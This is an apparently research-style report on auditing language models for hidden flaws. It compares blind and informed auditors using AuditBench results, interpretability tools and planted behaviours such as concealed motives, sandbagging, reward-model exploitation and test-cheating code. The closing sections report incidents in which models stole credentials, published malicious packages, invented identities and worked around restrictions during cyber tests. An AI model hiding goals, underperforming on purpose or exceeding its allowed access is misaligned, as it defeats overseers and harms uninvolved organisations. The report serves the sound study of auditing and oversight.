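Using a narrow tool to work through a list of suspicions is a blind search, like the earlier search through N equal areas. Suppose a model has exactly one of 20 suspected behaviours, and Bloom needs 100 conversations to test for each. Testing in random order takes 1,050 conversations on average, 10.5 times the 100 an informed auditor needs. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. If each test wrongly flags a clean model 5% of the time, 20 independent tests will flag it at least once 64% of the time.

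A broad search can shorten the list. Suppose 300 conversations with Petri narrow it to four behaviours, and the right one is among them 70% of the time. The auditor tests those four first, then the other 16 if none of the four is right. The average total falls to 850 conversations and the ratio to 8.5. If the four included the right behaviour only half the time, the broad search would save nothing. Even at 70%, the saving disappears if reading the broad search's transcripts takes as much effort as 200 conversations.

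Hints, like tools, take work to prepare but can be reused in many audits. The list of strategies in *ANCHOR* saves about 36 turns per success each time an auditor uses it. A target for the number of findings takes almost no work to write, but it makes the audit longer.

But some hints do harm, as the codebase did for reward hacking and the list of objectives did for DeepSeek. An auditor who doesn't know whether a hint will help can give it to only half of the runs. If the two halves get equal resources and take turns, the search uses at most about twice the resources that the more efficient approach would have needed alone.

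## What do interpretability tools save the auditor?

An auditor can get a hint about a flaw from inside the model as well as from another person. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. White-box tools let an auditor read or change these activations, which may reveal a flaw even if the model's replies never mention it.

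### How the tools work

*AuditBench* tests four kinds of white-box tool. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short description of its apparent meaning, such as "AI governance". The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and skips to the model's final step, which turns activations into predictions of the next word. This shows which words the model would predict without its later layers.

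An activation oracle is a copy of the base model trained further to answer questions about activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, inserts an activation into an oracle's first layer and asks the oracle whether the model believes it is in a test or in real use.

A steering vector changes a model's activations instead of reading them. To make one, researchers measure how activations differ between an honest answer and a dishonest one. They then add that difference to the model's activations as it writes, to try to make it disclose its flaw.

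These tools can produce far more output than an auditor can use. *AuditBench* runs the autoencoder on 50 fixed prompts and takes the 50 strongest features at each token. Another AI model then discards features about grammar, and tokens whose features have no common theme. Another problem is that oracles often give vague answers or invent details. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) changed their training and raised their score on a test of such faults from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is no better than chance.

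### The first large auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which describes an auditing game where the planted flaw was a motive. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores replies as a substitute for human judgement. The chatbot in the game had learned to seek high scores even where the reward model was wrong, and to keep this secret. The reward model had 52 errors it could exploit. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* lists some of the resulting habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. To win, an auditor had to find the single motive behind all of these habits.

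Three of the four human teams succeeded. They could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model queries. According to *Diff Mining*, tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team.

The game had four teams whose access differed in several ways, so it can't show how much the white-box tools contributed. When Marks and colleagues later gave the same challenge to their investigator agent, both interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. In one run they describe, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often. It then asked the model for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water.

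Anthropic has since used this kind of game to test natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment* reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and under 3% without it. At those rates, an auditor needs about 7 or 8 attempts per success with the tool and more than 33 without it, so the tool saves at least three quarters of the attempts.

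### Thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* compares tools on a much larger set of flaws. It trains each of its 14 behaviours into a model in four ways, which gives 56 models. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with that behaviour.

The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. The summary of *AuditBench* reports that before this step, the document-trained models confessed in reply to about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models to about 9%. The milder version of this training teaches a model to imitate replies that contain no confession, and the stronger version also teaches it to avoid examples of confessions.

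The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 settings it also had an extra tool. There were 16 runs per model in each setting, for a total of 11,648 runs, with ten guesses per run.

The most successful tools were black-box. With prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With text completion, the model continues plain text outside any conversation. These tools did no better than chat when the auditor had to write each input itself. They helped only in "scaffolded" versions, where a second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and runs them all. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation.

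| Auditor's tools | Success rate | Runs per success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% | 2.8 |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% | 4.5 |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% | 3.2 |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | 1.9 |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | 1.9 |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | 1.7 |

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. An error in the training data had caused some of the models given the stronger training to add invented user messages to their replies, so the researchers retrained them and repeated the experiments.

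White-box tools clearly raised the average success rate only for document-trained models with the milder training against confession, from 40.2% to 46.9%. For conversation-trained models with the milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training, the rate with white-box tools was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower than with chat alone. This is surprising because the training penalised only what the models wrote, not their activations.

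The success of the best black-box tool also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour can reproduce parts of them when it continues plain text, which gives this tool an advantage that it may not have with an accidental flaw. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with the stronger training, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 points.

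Some audits may also fail because the planted behaviour is too weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 smaller models from the same collection and kept only those that showed their behaviour in more than half of their replies to prompts chosen to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. An informed auditor would struggle to demonstrate the behaviour in the other six, so a blind auditor's failure on them is weak evidence about its skill. All the larger models behind the success rates above showed their behaviour more often than the unaltered model did.

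### One flaw, counted in runs

Averages don't show how much a tool can save on a particular flaw. One of the *AuditBench* behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when a conversation turns to specific laws. The table shows the results for the document-trained model with the milder training. The average number of runs per success is this report's own calculation.

| Auditor's tools | Successes in 16 runs | Runs per success |
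|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 | 16 |
| Chat and sparse autoencoder | 8 | 2 |
| Chat and activation oracle | 14 | 1.1 |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 15 | 1.1 |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 15 | 1.1 |

The autoencoder found features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The auditor then asked about AI policy until it noticed that the model opposed regulation of AI but not of other fields. This saved the auditor 14 of the 16 runs, but scaffolded prefilling saved about 15 without access to the model's internals.

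However, runs with a scaffolded tool may cost more, since one call can produce 100 replies of up to 128 tokens each. At the rates in the table, a run with scaffolded prefilling could cost up to 1.9 times as much as a run with the autoencoder and still be the cheaper way to find the flaw. But the autoencoder's output is the same in every run, so an auditor needs to compute it only once per model.

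The figure of 16 runs is also very uncertain because it is based on a single success. At 95% confidence, the true average could be anywhere from about 3 runs per success to more than 600. The researchers chose this case to show that a tool can make a difference, so it isn't typical.

In the other case they chose, a model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the auditor find this. With scaffolded user sampling, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

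### An auditor who knows which tool to use

Since the best tool varies, a useful benchmark is a partly informed auditor who doesn't know the flaw but knows which tool works best on it. Comparing a blind auditor with this benchmark measures how much worse the blind auditor does by choosing the wrong tool.

Two more behaviours from *AuditBench*, agreeing with users even when they are wrong and withholding information from users who might harm animals, show how much this knowledge can help. An auditor using only chat found the first in 17 of 64 runs and the second in 60. With transcripts from Petri, the broad auditing tool, an auditor found them in 41 and 37 runs. The table gives the average number of runs per success. The last column shows the larger result from dividing each auditor's averages by the benchmark's.

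| Auditor | Agreeing with users | Animal welfare | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses chat alone | 3.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Always uses Petri transcripts | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Tosses a coin before each run | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Knows the better tool | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1 |

Across both behaviours, chat succeeds in 60% of runs and Petri in 61%, so they look equally good. An auditor who knew which to use for each behaviour would succeed in 79%. An auditor who doesn't know can achieve most of that success rate by tossing a coin to choose between them. The resulting ratio is 1.4, lower than the 2 that applies when only one of two methods works, because here both work some of the time.

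These calculations treat the four models with each behaviour as equally hard, and leave out the roughly 318 Petri conversations that the researchers ran on each model beforehand. The two behaviours are also extreme examples. Across all 14 behaviours, the Petri transcripts made the auditor perform slightly worse.

Extending the calculation to all 13 settings and 56 models would require care, because chance again inflates the highest score. Suppose every setting had a true success rate of 35% on a given model. With 16 runs each, the highest-scoring of the 13 would succeed in 55% of its runs on average. An experimenter who used the highest score on each model as the benchmark would then conclude that knowing the best tool raises success from 35% to 55%, when it makes no difference.

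A simple correction is to choose the best tool for each model using 8 of its 16 runs, then score that tool on the other 8. In the example, this would give the correct 35% on average. When the tools do differ, this method can slightly underestimate the success rate, because the tool that does best in 8 runs is sometimes not the best one. Apart from chance, the benchmark's true success rate should lie between the uncorrected and corrected estimates.

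Chance is unlikely to explain the differences for the two behaviours in the table. Each count comes from 64 runs, and differences of 23 or 24 successes are more than four times the standard error.

### Later white-box tools

The results for white-box tools in *AuditBench* depend heavily on how the researchers built the tools. *AuditBench* derived its honesty steering from a single pair of contrasting answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used 50 scenarios and changed an activation only when it was on the dishonest side of a boundary.

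With this tool, the auditor found the behaviours of document-trained models in 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original steering tool. The original tool made the auditor less successful, but better construction brought it level with the best black-box tool on these models and roughly halved the runs needed per success compared with no steering. Herbster and colleagues did not test the improved tool on the conversation-trained models, where most tools fail.

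In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a small set of weights to a model so that it describes the behaviours it has learned. They trained these weights on hundreds of versions of one base model, each with a known planted behaviour. With the adapter, the auditor succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The corrected *AuditBench* gives 58.0% for its best black-box tool, so the adapter may no longer have a clear lead, although the figures probably come from different versions of the models.

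An adapter takes a lot of work to prepare, although auditors can reuse it on any model derived from the same base. It also works less well if the base already has the flaw. For two behaviours, the model described the flaw in 22% and 26% of replies when the flaw was added after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the base already had it. In the second case, an auditor would need 10 to 13 replies on average to see one correct description, instead of about 4 or 5.

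The adapter also gave some evidence of sandbagging in the sandbagging models that Taylor and colleagues' blue team had struggled with. Shenoy and colleagues found that 33.0% of these models' replies included claims of some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models with other flaws. If those two rates were fixed, about 64 replies would be enough to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error either way. But the replies did not correctly describe the sandbagging, so an auditor would still have to find the tests on which the models underperformed.

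### From a clue to a confirmed flaw

A blind auditor has to do three things that an informed auditor can skip or shorten: find a clue, form the right hypothesis from it, and confirm that hypothesis among others. Let s be the chance that a run produces a clue, h the chance that the auditor then forms the right hypothesis, and c the chance that the auditor confirms it. If runs are independent, the average number of runs per success is

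$$\frac{1}{s \cdot h \cdot c} = \frac{1}{s} \times \frac{1}{h} \times \frac{1}{c}$$

so each step multiplies the cost.

For the behaviour about AI regulation, the runs an auditor needs can be roughly split into a factor for finding a clue and a factor for using it. The autoencoder's output never changes, so the clue is available in every run. The auditor still fails in half of its runs, so using the clue, interpreting it and confirming the hypothesis together account for a factor of 2. With chat alone, the auditor needs 16 runs. If clues from chat are equally hard to use, finding one accounts for the remaining factor of 8, which the autoencoder removes. Scaffolded prefilling leaves a total factor of only 1.1, perhaps because its output states the behaviour more openly.

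*AuditBench* uses the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between the evidence a tool provides and the auditor's success. One reason for the gap is that auditors don't use their tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the auditor never tried it. Auditors with the ordinary version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brings out.

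A tool can also distract the auditor. Auditors who read summaries of Petri's transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of the auditors with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which the auditors with chat alone almost never raised. Honesty steering often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the auditor then investigated those faults.

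Even a good clue may not lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but auditors asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but auditors mistook it for flattery.

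The same loss occurs with the introspection adapter, which got 50 of the 56 models to describe their behaviour correctly at least some of the time. Even if all the auditor's successes were on those 50 models, it would have succeeded in only 66% of its runs on them. It therefore missed the behaviour in at least a third of those runs, even though the model could describe it. Some of these misses may still be failures to find the clue, since a model that rarely describes its behaviour correctly may not do so in a particular run.

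Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a copy of the model from Anthropic's game. With the adapter, the model's answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without it. The answers never revealed the motive behind the habits, which an auditor had to find to win the game, so the auditor would still have to infer it from the habits.

People can sometimes make better use of a tool's output than an AI auditor. In a blind game with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two clean ones, Anthropic's automated auditor exposed one of the saboteurs on its own. A person who read the auditor's highest-scoring transcripts found signs of sabotage in the other two.

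The *AuditBench* results leave out the work of confirming a hypothesis, because the grader picks the right answer out of the ten guesses. If a real auditor tests the guesses in random order, at 100 conversations each as in the earlier example with Bloom, a list with the right answer takes 550 conversations on average, and a list without it takes 1,000. The table shows the total conversations per success, assuming that all models are equally hard to audit and that the auditor makes a new list after each failure.

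| Chance that a list contains the right answer | Conversations per success | Ratio to an informed auditor's 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5% (chat alone) | 2,367 | 24 |
| 58.0% (scaffolded text completion) | 1,274 | 13 |
| 100% (a perfect tool) | 550 | 5.5 |

These ratios are hypothetical and leave out the work of making the lists. They show that a better tool saves the auditor from testing useless lists but doesn't shorten a list that contains the answer. To get below 5.5, the auditor would have to put the most likely guesses first or test several at once.

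A stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 might more often get from a clue to the right answer. The closest evidence on newer agents comes from a different task with no white-box tools. *How good are slop vestigators* gives twelve AI models the records of a wiki that a swarm of AI agents had used as a message board, and compares their reports with 38 findings from a human investigation. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5% on a score based mainly on how many of those findings a model reported.

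More time usually helped, but with diminishing returns. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with 10 minutes, 38.8% with 30 minutes and 48.6% with two hours. GPT-6 Astra did worse than expected, at 38.4%. When the researchers asked it for a longer report, its coverage of the findings rose by 6 percentage points, twice as much as the next biggest improvement. It had already found some of the missing facts but left them out of the shorter report.

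## What does the ratio leave out?

The competitive ratio divides one amount of effort by another, so it doesn't show how large either amount is. If an informed auditor needs a year to demonstrate a flaw, a blind auditor with a ratio of 2 needs two years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. If the informed auditor needs a minute, even a ratio of 50 means less than an hour's work. Reporting both amounts next to the ratio fixes this. A client deciding whether to pay for an audit needs the blind auditor's total, and the ratio shows how much of that total comes from not knowing the flaw.

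### Harm

The ratio counts every flaw equally, whether the flaw makes a chatbot flatter users too much or help with sabotage. Suppose a model has one of two flaws, a common mild one or a rare severe one, and an auditor can choose between two search strategies.

| Auditor | Hours for the mild flaw | Hours for the severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 2 | 40 |
| Blind, strategy A | 20 (ratio 10) | 120 (ratio 3) |
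| Blind, strategy B | 12 (ratio 6) | 240 (ratio 6) |

B has the better competitive ratio, 6 against A's 10. But suppose the severe flaw counts three times as much as the mild one, so that its ratios are multiplied by 3. A's ratios are then 10 for the mild flaw and 9 for the severe one, while B's are 6 and 18. A is now better, because its worst ratio is 10 and B's is 18. A is better whenever the severe flaw counts more than about 1.7 times as much as the mild one.

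Such weights are hard to defend, because people disagree about how much flattery is as bad as one act of sabotage. An auditor can avoid choosing them by reporting a separate ratio for each level of severity. For severe flaws, A's ratio is 3 and B's is 6, so a client who cares mainly about sabotage can choose A without quantifying the harm.

### Likelihood and budgets

The ratio also ignores what auditors know about how common each flaw is. Suppose past audits suggest that the flaw is the mild one 95% of the time. The table ranks the same two strategies in four ways. Regret here is the blind auditor's hours minus the informed auditor's, for the flaw where that difference is largest.

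| Measure | Strategy A | Strategy B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive ratio | 10 | 6 | B |
| Expected effort | 25 hours | 23.4 hours | B |
| Largest regret | 80 hours | 200 hours | A |
| Chance of finding the flaw within 120 hours | 100% | 95% | A |

Two of these rankings would reverse under different assumptions. If the mild flaw's share were 90% instead of 95%, A would have the lower expected effort, 30 hours against 34.8. If the budget were 15 hours instead of 120, B would still find the flaw 95% of the time and A never would. The ratio and the regret don't depend on a probability or a budget, so neither change would affect them. But a client with a fixed budget and good records should use the chance of detection, whatever the ratio is.

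Boyar, Larsen and Maiti (2011), in *A Comparison of Performance Measures via Online Search*, found a similar disagreement in a simpler problem. A seller sees prices one at a time and accepts the first that reaches a chosen threshold, or the last price if none does. With prices between 1 and 100, their formulas give a best threshold of 10 when judged by the competitive ratio and 50.5 when judged by the largest shortfall from the best price. When judged by the average, the best threshold is 100, because a long enough series of prices will eventually include the highest.

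Strategies with the same ratio can also find different amounts within a budget. For the searcher on an endless road, who has to walk back to try the other direction, infinitely many strategies achieve the best possible ratio, 9. *Best-of-two-worlds analysis of online search* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Jin, 2018) compares doubling with a bolder rule, with trips of 4, 12, 32, 80 units and so on. Each trip is as long as a ratio of 9 allows if the target is at least 1 unit away. After walking 20 units, the bolder searcher has seen 16 units of road, while a searcher who doubles from 1 has seen 10 (calculated here from the paper's formulas).

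Angelopoulos and colleagues compare the rules in general by how much walking each needs to see a given length of road. They divide that distance by the least that any strategy with a competitive ratio of 9 would need. In the worst case, the result is 1.6 for the bold rule and 2.33 for doubling. An auditor who may run out of money before finding anything would therefore have a reason, not reflected in the competitive ratio, to prefer the bold rule.

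Whether one algorithm can do well on both the ratio and regret depends on the problem. Theorists usually study this over a long series of decisions and measure regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight, not against an informed auditor. Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, proved that an algorithm can match the best known ratio and also have a regret guarantee in a broad class of problems where switching between states is penalized. But *A Tale of Two Metrics* (2015) proved that in some problems, including very simple ones, no algorithm can keep the ratio below a constant while its regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions. An audit strategy with a good ratio may therefore not have low regret.

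To use probabilities, an auditor needs data on how often flaws occur. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and had five of its recent models write new final replies. It then graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure and used recent private conversations to check whether the public ones lead to the same failures at the same rates. They may not, because people who agree to share their chats may discuss less sensitive matters, and the public chats are several years old. Data like these can help an auditor decide where to look first, but only among kinds of failure that somebody already tracks.

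### Several flaws at once

Audits usually look for more than one flaw. Suppose 4 of 100 equal areas contain a flaw and the auditor checks the areas in random order. The auditor needs 80.8 checks on average to find all four flaws, and an informed auditor needs 4 to show them, so the ratio is 20.2. With a single flaw, the auditor needs 50.5 checks on average and the informed auditor needs 1, so the ratio is 50.5. The ratio is less than half as large with four flaws, although the whole search takes longer.

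The result also depends on when the auditor may stop. An auditor who doesn't know that there are four flaws has to check all 100 areas, while the informed auditor checks only four, which gives a ratio of 25. If the informed auditor must also prove that there is no fifth flaw, both check 100 areas and the ratio is 1. A ratio for several flaws therefore means little unless the stopping rule is stated and is the same for both auditors.

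Finding one flaw can also make the next easier to find. Suppose a model has an odd habit and a hidden motive behind it. An auditor starting from scratch needs 20 hours to find the habit or 60 to find the motive. An auditor who knows the habit needs only 10 more hours to find the motive, and one who knows the motive needs 5 more to find the habit. Finding both therefore takes 30 hours if the auditor finds the habit first and 65 if the auditor finds the motive first. Adding the times from separate experiments on each flaw would give 80 hours.

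One discovery can redirect the rest of an investigation. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The review had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. When Anthropic searched those in August, it found a fourth incident and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The fourth incident taught Anthropic more about the gaps in its search than about where a fifth might be, and an experiment with one planted flaw per model can't measure what an auditor learns in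 this way.

### Flaws that nobody has thought of

The ratio leaves out flaws that nobody has thought of. Someone has to describe a flaw to the informed auditor, so the maximum in the ratio's definition covers only flaws that people have written down.

Anthropic concluded that the incidents happened because the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company had already seen milder forms of both faults, but it wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The worst form emerged when a cybersecurity exercise mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no intended solution within the permitted systems, a situation Anthropic had never tested.

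Once the company knew about that situation, it built a simulated version. Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour had worried the company most, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. We calculate that an auditor who already had the simulation would need only about 1.25 runs on average to see the behaviour, not counting the work of building the simulation. The auditors before release never found the problem at that severity, so we can't calculate a ratio for the effort they spent searching.

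The best reply to this objection is that the list can grow. After each unexpected flaw is discovered, a laboratory can give the old model to new blind auditors and measure how much effort they need to find it. This would show whether auditing methods are getting better at finding flaws that were once unexpected. However, AI auditors may have read about the incident in training, and the list will still not include the next unexpected flaw.

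### Are planted flaws like accidental ones?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by narrow fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples that all concern one topic. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that this training leaves traces in a model's activations even when it processes unrelated text. They ran 33 fine-tuned models and the originals on random web pages and averaged the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and its original's at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the differences into words or used them to steer the fine-tuned model's writing. When they steered a model that had learned false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cakes.

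An AI agent that had this material and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the material did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. But ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no traces. A tool that reads such traces could greatly reduce the ratio for planted flaws without reducing it for flaws that arise in ordinary training.

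Minder and colleagues mostly removed the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data, although some models then learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found mixing less dependable. They used seven methods to plant three harmless behaviours in small models, and adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often with every method. In eight comparisons with equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, mixing clearly lowered an activation oracle's accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

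The researchers also trained new models on the altered models' outputs, a process called distillation. The oracle's output revealed the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on the original altered models and 16.3% on the distilled ones. If attempts are independent, an auditor needs an average of 2.4 attempts per success on the original models and 6.1 on the distilled ones. An informed auditor would need about the same effort for both, because the behaviour shows equally often. The ratio is therefore about 2.5 times as high for the distilled models, only because the flaw was planted differently. This calculation is not in the paper, and the models were much smaller than commercial ones.

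Prasanna and colleagues found that distillation had the opposite effect, with distilled copies confessing more readily than the originals. An oracle reads activations instead of relying on confessions, so the same method of planting a flaw can make it easier to find with one tool and harder to find with another.

Planted flaws can also leak into ordinary replies. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined *AuditBench* models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents about a fictional AI system, PRISM-4. Of 18,584 replies, 15.2% mentioned the system or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 such replies, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as documented fact. At these rates, an auditor reading random replies would find such a description in about one in 32, by this report's calculation. A model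 with an accidental flaw would have no invented documents to repeat.

Commenters dispute how much this affects published results. The leaking models were Qwen models, and one of the makers of *AuditBench* replied that its core results used Llama models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage to the models was weak, but agreed that their behaviours were more conspicuous than is ideal for testing auditors.

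Planted flaws can also be harder to find than accidental ones, as Taylor and colleagues suspected was true of their sandbagging models. A ratio measured on planted flaws could therefore be too low or too high for accidental ones, and nobody has measured by how much.

### Tools fitted to the test

If laboratories compete for a low ratio, they have a reason to build tools specialised for finding planted flaws. Suppose an informed auditor needs one run to demonstrate any flaw, and a blind auditor needs 10, whether the flaw is planted or accidental. A developer tunes a tool until it reliably detects the traces of narrow fine-tuning. The blind auditor now needs 2 runs for planted flaws but still needs 10 for accidental ones. The published ratio falls from 10 to 2, although the auditor is no better at finding accidental flaws.

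Hiding some planted flaws from the toolmakers only partly prevents this, because flaws planted in the same way may leave the same kind of trace. The laboratory should also withhold at least one planting method. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways, including distilled ones, and reporting how often each model shows its behaviour.

The same problem can affect a developer's own safety tests. After the incidents, Anthropic added tests for the behaviours involved, including an exercise that can't be solved within the permitted systems. If a later model does well on that exercise, its developers may have fixed the recklessness or only taught the model to handle that exercise. A test not used in training is better evidence. Anthropic used such a test for biased reasoning, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of it among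 the company's released models.

### Damage done by the tests

The tests that led to these incidents harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part. Anthropic had told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

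Similar things happened in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on. The institute's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those 10 runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in all.

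Milder cases have come from other tests and from everyday work inside Anthropic. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal.

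A ratio that counts queries, hours or the auditor's own spending leaves out this damage, because other people bear it. Including the damage may not change the ratio. Suppose a blind auditor needs 20 runs and an informed auditor needs 2, at $100 a run, and each run does $10,000 of damage on average. Counting the damage raises the blind auditor's total from $2,000 to $202,000 and the informed auditor's from $200 to $20,200, but the ratio is 10 either way. At the rate of 9 in 43, about four of the blind auditor's 20 runs would include unsanctioned actions, while usually neither of the informed auditor's two would.

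Limiting the damage is better than trying to assign it a value. A laboratory could count only runs in an environment that the model can't leave, just as it should compare only auditors that stay below a maximum rate of false alarms. The limit would apply to both auditors, and the extra work of building the environment would count as part of the audit effort. AISI now requires a positive reason for allowing internet access and is adding monitoring that can block a model's actions in real time.

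A sealed environment may also hide the flaw. The institute had allowed internet access to measure what the models could do under the same conditions as a human attacker. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for the real internet. An informed auditor would face the same problem, since knowing the flaw doesn't make it safe to demonstrate on real systems.
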